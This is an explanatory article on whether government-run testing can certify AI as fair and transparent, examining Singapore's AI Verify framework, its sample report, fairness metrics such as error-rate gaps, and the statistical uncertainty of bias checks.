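# Can government-run automated tests certify that AI is fair and transparent?

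## From ethical principles to things a test can check

AI governance testing means checking an AI system, and how an organisation builds and runs it, against stated ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and safety. Most of it consists of technical tests and process checks. In a technical test, someone runs software on a model or its outputs and gets a number, such as the difference between the model's error rates for men and women. A process check records whether the organisation took a certain step, such as telling customers that it uses AI. The answer is yes, no or not applicable, and is backed by documents.

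Several governments now run such tests or write the rules for them. Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit, in 2022. In the United Kingdom, the Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) presents a testing framework for departments' own AI projects. The Australian Government's *Statement 27* requires agencies to test AI for bias, explainability and transparency. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for rating fairness, and China's standards for generative AI prescribe banks of test questions. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, has outlined a standard on AI testing that would cover which objectives are suited to testing and which need another method of evaluation. The European Union's AI Act sets strict legal requirements for high-risk systems.

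Several steps separate a legal duty to be fair from a test of fairness. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe five layers: law, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. They complain that laws such as the EU's may require a fairness assessment without naming the method, benchmark or tool, so two assessors can assess the same system in quite different ways.

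### The chain from principle to evidence

Early on, Singapore's designers had to work out how to make ethical principles testable. *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), a short design paper from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), lists what a testable principle needs: a definition, testable criteria, a testing process, metrics and thresholds. The current version, the government's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, arranges the material as principle, outcome, process and evidence. A bank that uses a model to decide loan applications can illustrate how this works for two principles.

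The fairness principle is that AI should not result in "unintended and inappropriate discrimination against individuals or groups". The first outcome under it is much narrower. It is a quantitative analysis of the model's predictions against the ground truth, the record of what really happened. In the process, the bank picks a sensitive feature (such as gender or race) and a fairness metric (a formula that compares decisions or errors between groups), then measures how far the error rates differ. The evidence is the value the tool returns.

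The first step drops the word "inappropriate". Whether a gap of eight percentage points is appropriate depends on its cause and on what the bank could have done about it, and the formula includes neither. The metric also misses unfairness outside the predictions. A bank that advertises its loans only in wealthy districts can still have equal error rates. The metric compares only the groups the bank chose, and its value describes one dataset at one time. Ticking "yes" in the box at the end of the chain confirms only that the bank did the analysis, so a bank that finds a wide gap can truthfully tick it.

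The definition of fairness also changed. The 2021 design paper described a fair system as one that makes the same decision when an attribute changes. A model that is not given an applicant's gender automatically meets that definition, but it may still refuse far more creditworthy women than men because it relies on, say, an unbroken employment record. The current framework keeps the older definition as a separate check, based on internal documentation, and uses the technical test to measure error rates.

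Transparency is broken down in the same way. The principle concerns disclosure that lets affected people understand the result. The outcome is that the organisation informs them at suitable points, "where possible", and it may withhold information for reasons that include intellectual property. The processes include writing an in-house communication policy, telling people that the product uses AI, and giving them the factors behind a decision. The evidence is the policy document or the correspondence. Our bank can satisfy all this with a notice on page nineteen of its terms and conditions, because the test checks that a text exists rather than whether people understand the result, which was the point of the principle.

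The framework goes further in one transparency check for generative AI, where it suggests interviews, questionnaires or recorded sessions to find out whether test users know they are dealing with a machine. These would provide real evidence of what users understand, but they need people and time, and no toolkit can produce that evidence by itself. At the 2022 launch, only explainability, robustness and fairness had technical tests, according to the launch account on the OECD's AI website, *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*. The other five principles had only process checks. Combining technical tests with process checks is still a merit, because few evaluation resources address both how an organisation builds a system and what the system then does, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*.

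The threshold, the last item on the 2021 list, is the weakest because, according to the design paper, acceptable values "often do not exist", whether from industry or regulators.

### The confusion matrix

The fairness test compares error rates, which come from a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose the bank runs the model on 200 past loans with known outcomes, as if they were new applications. "Positive" means the model predicts repayment and so approves the loan. The numbers are invented.

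| | Borrower repaid | Borrower defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 100 |
| Model refuses | 30 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Every rate divides one cell by a row total or a column total.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Meaning for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90 / 120 | 75% | Good borrowers whom the model approves |
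| False negative rate | 30 / 120 | 25% | Good borrowers whom it refuses |
| False positive rate | 10 / 80 | 12.5% | Defaulters whom it approves |
| True negative rate | 70 / 80 | 87.5% | Defaulters whom it refuses |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 100 | 90% | Approvals that end in repayment |
| False discovery rate | 10 / 100 | 10% | Approvals that end in default |
| Negative predictive value | 70 / 100 | 70% | Refusals that avoid a default |

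The choice of denominator matters because different people care about different rates. An applicant who would repay cares about the false negative rate, because it gives the chance of a wrongful refusal. The bank's treasurer probably cares more about the false discovery rate, which tracks money lost. To turn any of these rates into a fairness metric, the bank fills in one table for each group and compares the results. The AI Verify framework lists ten such comparisons for models that sort people into classes, eight of which compare rates from this table.

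The meaning of a published rate depends on which outcome the tester calls positive. If the bank had defined "positive" as a predicted default, the 30 wrongly refused borrowers would be its false positives. The table also includes only people who received a loan, because applicants the bank turned away in earlier years have no repayment record to use as ground truth. If the old loan officers were prejudiced, the applicants they unfairly refused are missing from the test.

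### Whether the number captures the concept

The problem that runs through the chain is one of construct validity, social scientists' term for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; published in conference proceedings in 2021) brought the idea into the debate on algorithmic fairness. The paper starts from the point that socioeconomic status, risk of reoffending and fairness, unlike height, cannot be observed directly. Researchers have to infer such constructs from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

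A clear example comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but the models they used predicted future care costs instead. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. A bias check that used cost as its ground truth would have repeated the error and might well have rated the model as fair.

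Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Measurements should:

- look plausible (face validity);
- cover the whole concept (content);
- agree with other sound measures of it (convergent);
- stay distinct from measures of other things (discriminant);
- predict related facts (predictive);
- support reasonable hypotheses about the concept (hypothesis);
- have acceptable consequences when people act on them (consequential).

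They add reliability, meaning that repeated measurements should give similar results, and cite a New York teacher whom a model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They see validity as always a matter of degree, which fits poorly with any scheme that ends in a pass.

People also disagree about what fairness is. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists compared false positive rates and showed that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company replied by comparing positive predictive values, saying that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. In Jacobs and Wallach's reading, the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and the mathematics hid this choice of values from the people it affected most.

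Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the argument to generative AI with a four-level scheme. People start with a broad "background concept" and narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. From that definition they build measurement instruments, which they use to produce measurements. For text that demeans social groups, the systematized concept might be a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and the instrument might be a set of trained annotators with written guidelines. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the systematized concept as a separate level because users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can debate a definition, but few of them can challenge a classifier.

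The second level of the Singaporean chain is less detailed than this scheme's. Its fairness outcome is an instruction to carry out an analysis, and the system's owner decides what fairness means by choosing the metric. Under the framework, owners should document that choice and, where feasible, consult the communities affected. This is sensible, but two banks can still measure different things under the same heading.

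Ready-made tests often lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a scoring rule. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking which benchmarks ranked the models alike. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases, matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

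A typical BBQ item shows why. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong; the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The finding has limits, since results from different bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another and "bias" may cover several separate things. Still, a regulator who accepted BBQ accuracy as proof of low bias would partly be rewarding general ability.

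### Test, audit, certificate

A certificate requires more than a valid number, and the terms used in ordinary product safety help explain the difference. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, defines these terms, and a coffee pot can illustrate them.

A test determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as when a laboratory measures whether current leaks into the pot's casing. An audit gathers information and evaluates it against criteria fixed in advance, as when an inspector compares the factory's records with a quality standard. Certification is a statement by an independent third party that the pot meets stated requirements; the National Academies in the United States give the UL safety mark as an example. If the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration instead. Accreditation is a formal statement that the laboratory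 or certifier is competent and impartial. Conformity assessment is the overall process of demonstrating that the pot meets its requirements.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST guide, points out that a test contains no such statement and can only serve as a basis for one. Its most important warning for AI is about standards that leave something out. If buyers want to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not meet that objective, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. Factory audits are also limited. The National Academies note that approving a manufacturer's quality system does not assure the quality of its product, and a bank can likewise have exemplary AI policies and a poor model.

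Under these definitions, a government department that tests a system it means to buy is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for a second party's statement of conformity. A company that runs AI Verify on its own model is a first party, so it can issue at most a declaration on its own, even though the software is official.

Much confusion about AI testing comes from merging three questions: whether anyone can measure the property, whether an outsider can verify the measurement, and whether a pass justifies a certificate. The answers can differ for the same property. Anyone with a browser can verify that the bank has published a notice about its use of AI, but the notice is a poor measure of whether applicants understand why they were refused. The bank can measure the gap in its false negative rates precisely if it records gender.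 An outsider cannot confirm the figure without the loan records and some access to the model, and the launch account of AI Verify presents keeping both inside the company as an advantage.

Suppose an outsider does get access and confirms a gap of three points. A certificate attests that the system meets a stated requirement, so someone must first have stated one. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists "Is some bias acceptable?" among the questions that standards for a bias audit have to settle. AI Verify leaves that question to its users. According to its launch account, the scheme does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is free of bias, and businesses set their own benchmarks. Under those terms, the bank with the three-point gap passes if it decided beforehand that a four-point gap was acceptable.

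## How Singapore's AI Verify turns a model into a report

In its July 2021 design paper, PDPC proposed that companies using AI to serve customers check their own claims about their systems against 12 ethical principles. Two principles, repeatability and reproducibility, later became one, so there are now 11.

Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced AI Verify in Davos in May 2022. The launch press release, Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), offered companies a way to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner". The pilot version covered eight of the principles. An annex to the release, MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work* (MDDI is the ministry's current abbreviation), explains why the government chose those eight. It wanted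 at least one principle from each of five groups, preferred principles for which open-source tools or established methods existed, and left out cybersecurity and data governance because other certification schemes dealt with them. What the government tested first therefore depended partly on what software was already available. The pilot toolkit worked mainly on tables of data and on models of up to about two gigabytes.

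The government published the code on GitHub on 7 June 2023, according to the timeline on AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page. That month it also set up the foundation with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft to develop the tool further. By then the checklists covered all 11 principles, but the toolkit could not test generative AI. The framework has covered generative AI since 29 May 2025. The toolkit's technical tests are still for "traditional AI", the scheme's name for models that classify or predict. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests generative models. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed AI Verify with PDPC, announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms in October 2026.

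### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose the bank from the previous section wants a report on its loan model. Its staff install the toolkit on the bank's own computers, so the model and the customer records stay in-house. They start by picking a report template or laying out pages from ready-made charts, and that choice determines which tests and checklists they need to complete, as AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains.

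The technical tests need a file containing the trained model and a table of test cases. For the fairness test, the bank must also supply the true outcomes and name at least one sensitive feature, such as gender in AI Verify Foundation's example command. The software sends each row to the model and records the prediction. The foundation calls this black-box testing because the software uses only the model's inputs and outputs, even though it has the whole model file.

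The fairness test calculates the gaps between groups, using a metric that an on-screen decision tree helps the bank choose. The explainability test estimates how much each input column contributes to the predictions, usually with a method called SHAP. The robustness test alters the test data and measures accuracy again. For tables, it uses a "boundary attack", which adds enough noise to a row to make the model misclassify it, then removes as much noise as it can while the prediction stays wrong. For images, it applies corruptions such as blur.

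The toolkit packages existing, widely used open-source libraries for these methods, including SHAP, the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, AIF360 and Fairlearn, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

Meanwhile the bank's compliance staff can work through the toolkit's process checklists, which contain 85 checks in version 2.0, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. They answer each one and can add an explanation. The software then combines their answers with the test results and adds standard paragraphs headed "What it means" and "Recommendations". Companies can customise their reports, but the foundation reserves the name "AI Verify Report" for unmodified ones that follow the framework.

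### How much of the framework is a technical test

The 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 112 checks. Five of them call for a technical test.

| Principle | Checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | None; documents alone |
| Explainability | 2 | One, for traditional AI |
| Reproducibility | 12 | None; documents alone |
| Safety | 17 | One, for generative AI |
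| Security | 14 | None; documents alone |
| Robustness | 10 | One, for both kinds of AI |
| Fairness | 11 | Two: one for traditional AI, one for generative AI |
| Data governance | 6 | None; documents alone |
| Accountability | 16 | None; documents alone |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | None; documents alone |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | None; documents alone |

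A loan model and a chatbot therefore each get three technical tests, but not the same three, and the chatbot gets no explainability test. The framework acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model produced a particular output, and suggests accountability and clear communication as substitutes.

Some of the remaining 107 checks involve real measurements, but the company chooses the method and files the result as a document. One reproducibility check requires the company to run the same input several times and compare the outputs. A data governance check asks for evidence that the company has looked for personal information in what its model generates. The number of checks is also a poor measure of their importance, since one well-chosen fairness test can reveal more than ten policy documents do. Still, the evidence for seven of the 11 ethical principles consists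 entirely of documents, so it would be misleading to say that software tests AI against all 11.

### The sample report

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is the best example of what the toolkit produces. It runs to 71 pages and is dated 6 June 2023, the day before the code became public. It covers a model that the fictitious ABC Company uses to predict whether loan applicants will default. The foundation calls the download a "dummy report" on its *AI Verify Toolkit* page. The figures are not evidence about any real lender, but they show how the template presents a very bad model.

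The summary page gives the number of tests successfully run as "3 / 3". The two other possible outcomes are "failed to complete" and "skipped by user". A test therefore counts as successfully run if the software finishes it, whatever the result, but a hurried reader could easily think the model passed all three tests.

The model performed poorly even on the original test data, where its accuracy was 50%. With only two possible answers, random guessing would do as well, and always predicting the more common outcome would do at least as well. The report contains no comment on this. Its standard text describes the fall in accuracy to 26% on the altered data as large and lists remedies such as adding noise to the training data.

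The 26% figure is not very useful either. One original row describes an applicant aged 86 with an income of 64,570, a gender code of 1 and a race code of 2. In the altered version, the applicant is 0 years old, with a gender code of about 233,600 and a race code of about 37,768, and the model's prediction changes. No real applicant could have these values, so the result is a poor guide to how the model would handle a typing error or a dishonest applicant. The technique was designed for images, and a note in the annex advises caution when applying it to tables. Just below the figures of 50% and 26%, the annex also states that performance on the two datasets is the same.

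#### Small gaps in a useless model

For its fairness test, the fictitious company chose gender as the sensitive feature and measured the gaps between genders in two metrics. These were the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative predictions that are right. The software calculates each gap twice, once with each of the two outcomes treated as positive.

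| Metric | Gap, class 0 | Gap, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Zero would mean no difference between the genders, and the gaps range from 0.6 to 4 percentage points. These results look good on their own, but a model that has learned almost nothing might also produce them.

To see why, suppose our bank sacks its model and tosses a coin for each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and that 600 people in each group would repay. The coin approves about 500 women, of whom 300 would repay and 200 would default. It does the same for the men. The false discovery rate is 40% in both groups, and so is the negative predictive value. Half of the creditworthy women are refused a loan, as are half of the creditworthy men. Every gap is close to zero, and the bank is heading for bankruptcy. (If women and men repaid at different rates,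 the coin would still refuse the same share of good borrowers in each group, but the false discovery rates would differ.)

The gap between two groups' error rates can be small even when both rates are high, so the reader also needs the rates themselves and a comparison of the model's accuracy with that of a trivial rule. The sample report gives the accuracy figure, but in the robustness test, two pages before the fairness results. Someone who turns straight to the fairness pages could conclude that the company has a good model that treats men and women alike.

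The same reader would also miss a more serious problem in the explainability chart, which ranks the model's eight inputs by their influence on its predictions. Loan amount comes first, followed by income and age. Gender is fourth and race fifth, both ahead of home ownership. In a real lending model, this could well be the most important finding in the report. The accompanying text, without mentioning gender or race, advises the company to consider sharing the factors with its stakeholders. It allows the company to group them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive" if disclosure would compromise intellectual property or confidential information.

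The fairness test gives no results for race because the company selected only gender. The small gender gaps don't show that the model ignores gender, since a model can use an attribute and still make errors at similar rates in each group. The report also includes a process check on counterfactual fairness, the idea that a decision should not change when an attribute such as gender changes. This check is answered "yes", but the report gives no test result for it.

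#### Figures that do not add up

Some of the annex's fairness figures are inconsistent. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the positive predictive value is the share that are correct. The two must add up to 100% in any group, so the gap between men and women should be the same size for both. For class 0, the annex gives gaps of 0.04 and 0.026, a difference too large to come from rounding. It also swaps the definitions of two metrics, describing false negatives as errors among actual negatives and false positives as errors among actual positives.

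The report also has no key for "class 0" and "class 1", or for "gender:0" and "gender:1", so the reader cannot tell whether the widest gap works against women or men, or whether it concerns predicted defaults or predicted repayments. Later versions of the toolkit may have fixed these problems. But the foundation offered this document to show companies what a report looks like, and none of the software's routines caught an inconsistency that simple arithmetic would reveal.

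#### Thirty-two answers of "yes"

The company's answers to the 85 process checks (32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable") are placeholders. In nearly every checklist the answers repeat in that order, and each explanation reads "This is a sample elaboration." The summary page still defines "yes" as meaning that documentary evidence exists. The reader of a real report would see the same sentence and would have to ask the company for the documents.

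The standard paragraphs can also make a large claim from a single ticked box. In 2023, the principle on social and environmental well-being had only one check. The sample company answered "yes", and the resulting text says the company has considered the system's broader impact on society and the environment. Under explainability, a "no" produced a warning about the risks of choosing a model that is hard to interpret, although the model is, according to its filename, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is among the easiest kinds to interpret.

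The company answered "yes" to 38% of all the checks, or 52% of those it considered applicable. The company itself decides which checks apply. The template sensibly prints neither percentage, but for each principle it lists the criteria the company has not fully met, with a note on the risks. A real company that published 29 honest "no" answers would tell its customers far more than most companies do.

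### Why there is no pass mark

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet for prospective users, sums up the scheme's position on ethical standards as "no pass or fail". In 2021, however, PDPC aimed to add thresholds suited to particular contexts in later versions. Future of Privacy Forum explains that the pilot left them out because AI, its uses and testing methods were all changing quickly. IMDA planned to develop the thresholds as more companies used the tool.

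The 2025 framework still has none. For generative AI, it leaves the company to identify who will decide whether the scores are acceptable, such as the system's owner or a risk team. Its standard for repeatability is weaker than before. The 2023 checklist allowed repeated results to differ by up to 1.96 standard deviations either way, if the data followed a normal distribution. The current version refers to the "accepted limits of the AI system owner", so the company now sets the limit. The likely reason for the change is that generative models often answer the same question differently each time.

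There is a good case for not setting a pass mark, because how much a gap matters depends on what the model is used for. A gap of four percentage points might be trivial in a model that recommends songs but serious in one that decides who gets a mortgage, so a single limit would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. The government also had few accepted limits to borrow, and if it had invented one, people would have trusted it more than it deserved because it appeared in an official tool.

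Another consideration is that AI Verify is voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could stay away. Without a fail mark, it can find out how bad its model is and perhaps fix it. This suits Singapore's approach, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls light-touch. The country wants AI investment, and as a small market it expects to adapt to other countries' rules more than to set its own.

The government also hoped to make companies' results comparable. The Ministry of Communications and Information described self-testing as a common basis for companies to declare their results. Shared tests help buyers compare reports from several suppliers, and if enough companies used them, the results could eventually show what a normal gap looks like in, say, consumer lending. The scheme's designers have also mapped the framework to others, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for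 managing AI, which should save work for companies that sell in several countries.

But the freedom given to companies undermines that comparability. If two banks choose different metrics, groups and test data, their charts will have the same layout, but it may still be impossible to tell which bank's model is fairer. The toolkit's stated purpose is to verify a system's claimed performance, so a company can make verification easier by claiming less. The sample report's fairness section has no recommendation for further action if the company considers the gaps "negligible and acceptable". The applicants harmed by the errors might disagree, but a company doesn't fail anything by answering "no" to the checks on consulting them.

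The argument from context also does not explain why the sample report lacks basic warnings. Nobody needs an ethical standard to point out that a model is no better than a coin toss, that no applicant has a gender code of 233,600, or that two figures contradict each other. A warning for any model that cannot beat the rule "always predict the more common outcome" would be as useful for song recommendations as for mortgages. The template already describes one drop in accuracy as large, so its designers were willing to build in some judgement. The lack of basic warnings is much harder to defend than the lack of a fairness threshold, which was reasonable in 2022 because there was little evidence on which to base one.

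### Documented use by companies

The plan to derive thresholds from experience depends on companies using the tool and sharing what they find. At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information named ten participants that had "tested and/or provided feedback", including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The companies' statements in IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners* show that this wording covers very different kinds of involvement.

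NCS, an IT services company, gives the most definite account of testing the software. It tested an early version on a transport project in April 2022, and Singapore's Land Transport Authority confirms that its joint project with NCS contributed to the testing. X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, says it worked on the toolkit with IMDA and tested it across its business processes. DBS refers to developing and testing some of IMDA's approaches over several years. Singapore Airlines, Google and Amazon's cloud division AWS say they contributed to the project, while Meta and Microsoft mostly praise it.

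X0PA also appears on AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* page, which describes its efforts to reduce bias in hiring. The statements from 2022 are good evidence that large companies took an interest and that a few ran the software. None of them includes a fairness gap, an accuracy figure or any other test result, so they can't be used to set a threshold.

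## How a bias check is calculated, and how certain it is

The loan model in the first section approved 75% of the borrowers who went on to repay. To check the model for bias, the bank splits its 200 test loans by group. Suppose 100 went to women and 100 to men, and 60 borrowers in each group repaid. The split is invented, but the totals match the earlier table.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positives, TP) | 42 | 48 |
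| Repaid, model refuses (false negatives, FN) | 18 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model approves (false positives, FP) | 4 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model refuses (true negatives, TN) | 36 | 34 |

All ten of AI Verify's fairness metrics come from counts like these. The main ones are:

| Metric | Formula for each group | Women | Men | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
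| Disparate impact | The same rates, as a ratio | 46% | 54% | 0.85 |
| True positive rate gap | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| False positive rate gap | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| False discovery rate gap | FP / (TP + FP) | 8.7% | 11.1% | 2.4 points |
| False omission rate gap | FN / (FN + TN) | 33.3% | 26.1% | 7.2 points |

Selection parity and disparate impact don't take into account whether applicants repaid. The other four measures do, and the largest gap among them is the one that matters most to creditworthy women, who are refused 30% of the time, compared with 20% for creditworthy men.

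Eight of AI Verify's metrics are gaps in error rates or success rates, but they make only four separate comparisons, because each error rate has a matching success rate with a gap of the same size. Ratios of those matching rates can differ enough that one passes a fairness check and the other fails. In the worked example in DSSG's *Understanding Output*, part of the manual for an open-source bias toolkit called Aequitas, any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair. By that standard, the bank passes on true positive rates, with a ratio of 0.875, but fails on false negative rates, with a ratio of 1.5, although both ratios describe the same 120 borrowers.

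### Errors in the instructions

As of September 2025, the AI Verify Foundation's guide to its metrics had two definitions swapped. It defined the false negative rate as the share of wrong predictions among actual negatives, and the false positive rate as the share among actual positives. The usual formula for the false negative rate is FN / (TP + FN), where the denominator is the number of actual positives, as in RDocumentation's *fnr_parity*, a page about a widely available statistics package. The guide's definitions also contradicted its own introduction, which correctly described a false negative as an actual positive that the model gets wrong.

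For our bank, the mistake would reverse the finding. The real false negative rate is 30% for women and 20% for men, but the guide's wording would give 10% for women and 15% for men, making women seem to do better.

The mistake may affect only the text. The software's reference page, AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification*, names the metrics but gives no formulas, so it doesn't show whether the software has the same mistake. It also doesn't show whether the software calculates selection parity and disparate impact from the number of positive predictions in each group, as the guide defines them, or from the rate, as is usual. If a bank approved half of 900 men and half of 100 women, the rates would be equal but the numbers would differ by 400. The software probably uses rates, but a tester should check before relying on it.

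### Fairness to individuals

All these metrics describe groups, and Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) point out in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* that a group average may misrepresent the people in it. Individual fairness requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, get similar outcomes. Few real applicants match that closely, so a tester needs a formula for how similar two people are, and somebody has to decide, for example, how many years of steady employment make up for a smaller salary. Counterfactual fairness requires that a woman would have got the same decision had she been a man. Swapping the gender code and rerunning the model is easy, but it leaves everything else in her file unchanged, including career breaks she might not have taken as a man. A fuller test needs a diagram of which inputs depend on gender, and drawing one requires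 assumptions that can't be derived from the bank's data alone.

### How AI Verify's fairness tree picks a metric

AI Verify Foundation counts more than 20 published fairness metrics and notes that no model can satisfy them all. To help users choose, it adapted a decision tree from Aequitas. Users start by entering the sensitive features, the benefit that the model allocates, and names for the people who should and shouldn't receive it. The tutorial, AI Verify Foundation's *9 select fairness metrics using fainess tree*, uses a low interest rate as the benefit and "qualified applicants" as the people who should get it. The tree then asks three questions:

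1. What do you consider fair: equal representation, correct predictions or wrong predictions? Users can select more than one.
2. Whose situation concerns you more? The options are qualified people who receive the opportunity, qualified people who miss out, unqualified people who receive it and unqualified people who don't.
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model? The answer determines whether the metric's denominator is the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

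The guide's example is a model that predicts whether a job applicant will get the job. The employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified candidates, so it chooses "correct predictions" and then "qualified people receiving opportunity". A human makes the final decision, so the answer to the last question is no. The tree then leads to true positive rate parity, which compares the share of qualified women the model recommends with the share of qualified men it recommends.

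If the employer let the model decide, the denominator would become the people the model recommends. By the guide's logic, the metric would be positive predictive value parity, which compares the share of recommended women who are qualified with the share of recommended men who are. If the employer chose "wrong predictions" and worried about qualified people missing out, the metric would be the false negative rate if a human made the decision and the false omission rate if the model did. Choosing "equal representation" leads to selection parity or disparate impact.

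The tree would give our bank a gap of 10 points if a loan officer made the final decision, but 2.4 points if the model did. There is some logic in this, because someone who acts on predictions wants to know how reliable they are. But positive predictive value covers only approvals, so it leaves out the creditworthy people whom the model refuses, and in a fully automated bank no loan officer can correct those refusals.

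The tree does make users write down their reasons, which an auditor can then question. The software also calculates all ten metrics whatever answers users give, and the bank can include a chart of all ten in its report. A customer who sees only one or two metrics should ask for the rest.

### How much of a gap is luck

A test covers a sample of the people whom the model will judge, and a different sample would give a different gap. For a gap between two true positive rates, the usual 95% margin of error is:

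margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of truly qualified people tested in each group. Suppose a model approves 80% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, and the test includes 100 of each. Each group contributes 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, for a total of 0.0032. The square root of that is 0.057, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 11 percentage points. The test could easily show a gap of eight points even though the model treats both groups alike.

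| Qualified people tested in each group | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 22 points |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 400 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 3,070 | 2 points |

Our bank tested 60 creditworthy borrowers of each gender, so the margin of error on its 10-point gap is about 15 points. The model may treat creditworthy women much worse than men or slightly better, and the test can't show which. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

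Only qualified people, here the borrowers who repay, count towards the true positive rate. If 60% of borrowers repay, the bank needs to test more than 5,000 women and more than 5,000 men to get a margin of error of two percentage points. Only defaulters count towards the false positive rate, so a bank where 5% of customers default must test 2,000 women to find 100 who defaulted.

AI Verify's results format has fields for the group and the metric, but none for the group's size or a margin of error. So the AI Verify Foundation's sample report gives a gap of 0.006 without showing whether it was calculated from 50 people or 50,000. A margin of error would be easy to add, since the software already has the counts it needs.

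Margins of error also affect how a regulator should word a limit. If a model fails only when its gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, a bank can pass by testing very few people. A safer rule would require the whole margin of error around the measured gap to fall within the limit. Under a four-point limit, the bank would need to test about 770 creditworthy borrowers in each group, even if the measured gap were zero.

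#### Small and intersecting groups

A model can treat women and ethnic minorities fairly on average but treat minority women badly, so AI Verify reports a separate result for each combination of the selected features. The groups soon become very small. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 creditworthy women and 1,000 creditworthy men, and 5% of each belong to an ethnic minority. The margin of error for the gap in approval rates between women and men is 3.5 points. For the gap between the 50 minority women and the 950 majority men, it is 11 points. If the bank also splits everyone into five equal age bands, each band has ten minority women, and one extra refusal lowers their approval rate by ten points.

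Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations. If the bank compares 23 of them with the remaining one, it should expect about one gap outside its 95% margin even when the model treats everybody alike. A bias check is therefore least informative about the people most likely to suffer from an unusual combination of disadvantages. A bank can pool several years of loans or test more people from small groups, but running the software again on the same data won't help.

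### When nobody recorded the group

To run the fairness test, users must name the column in the test data that contains the sensitive feature, according to AI Verify Foundation's *7 provide test args*. A bank that never asked its customers about race has no such column and can't test for racial gaps, even if its model is biased. The bank may have had good reasons for not asking, such as privacy, but a postcode or surname can still bring race into its decisions.

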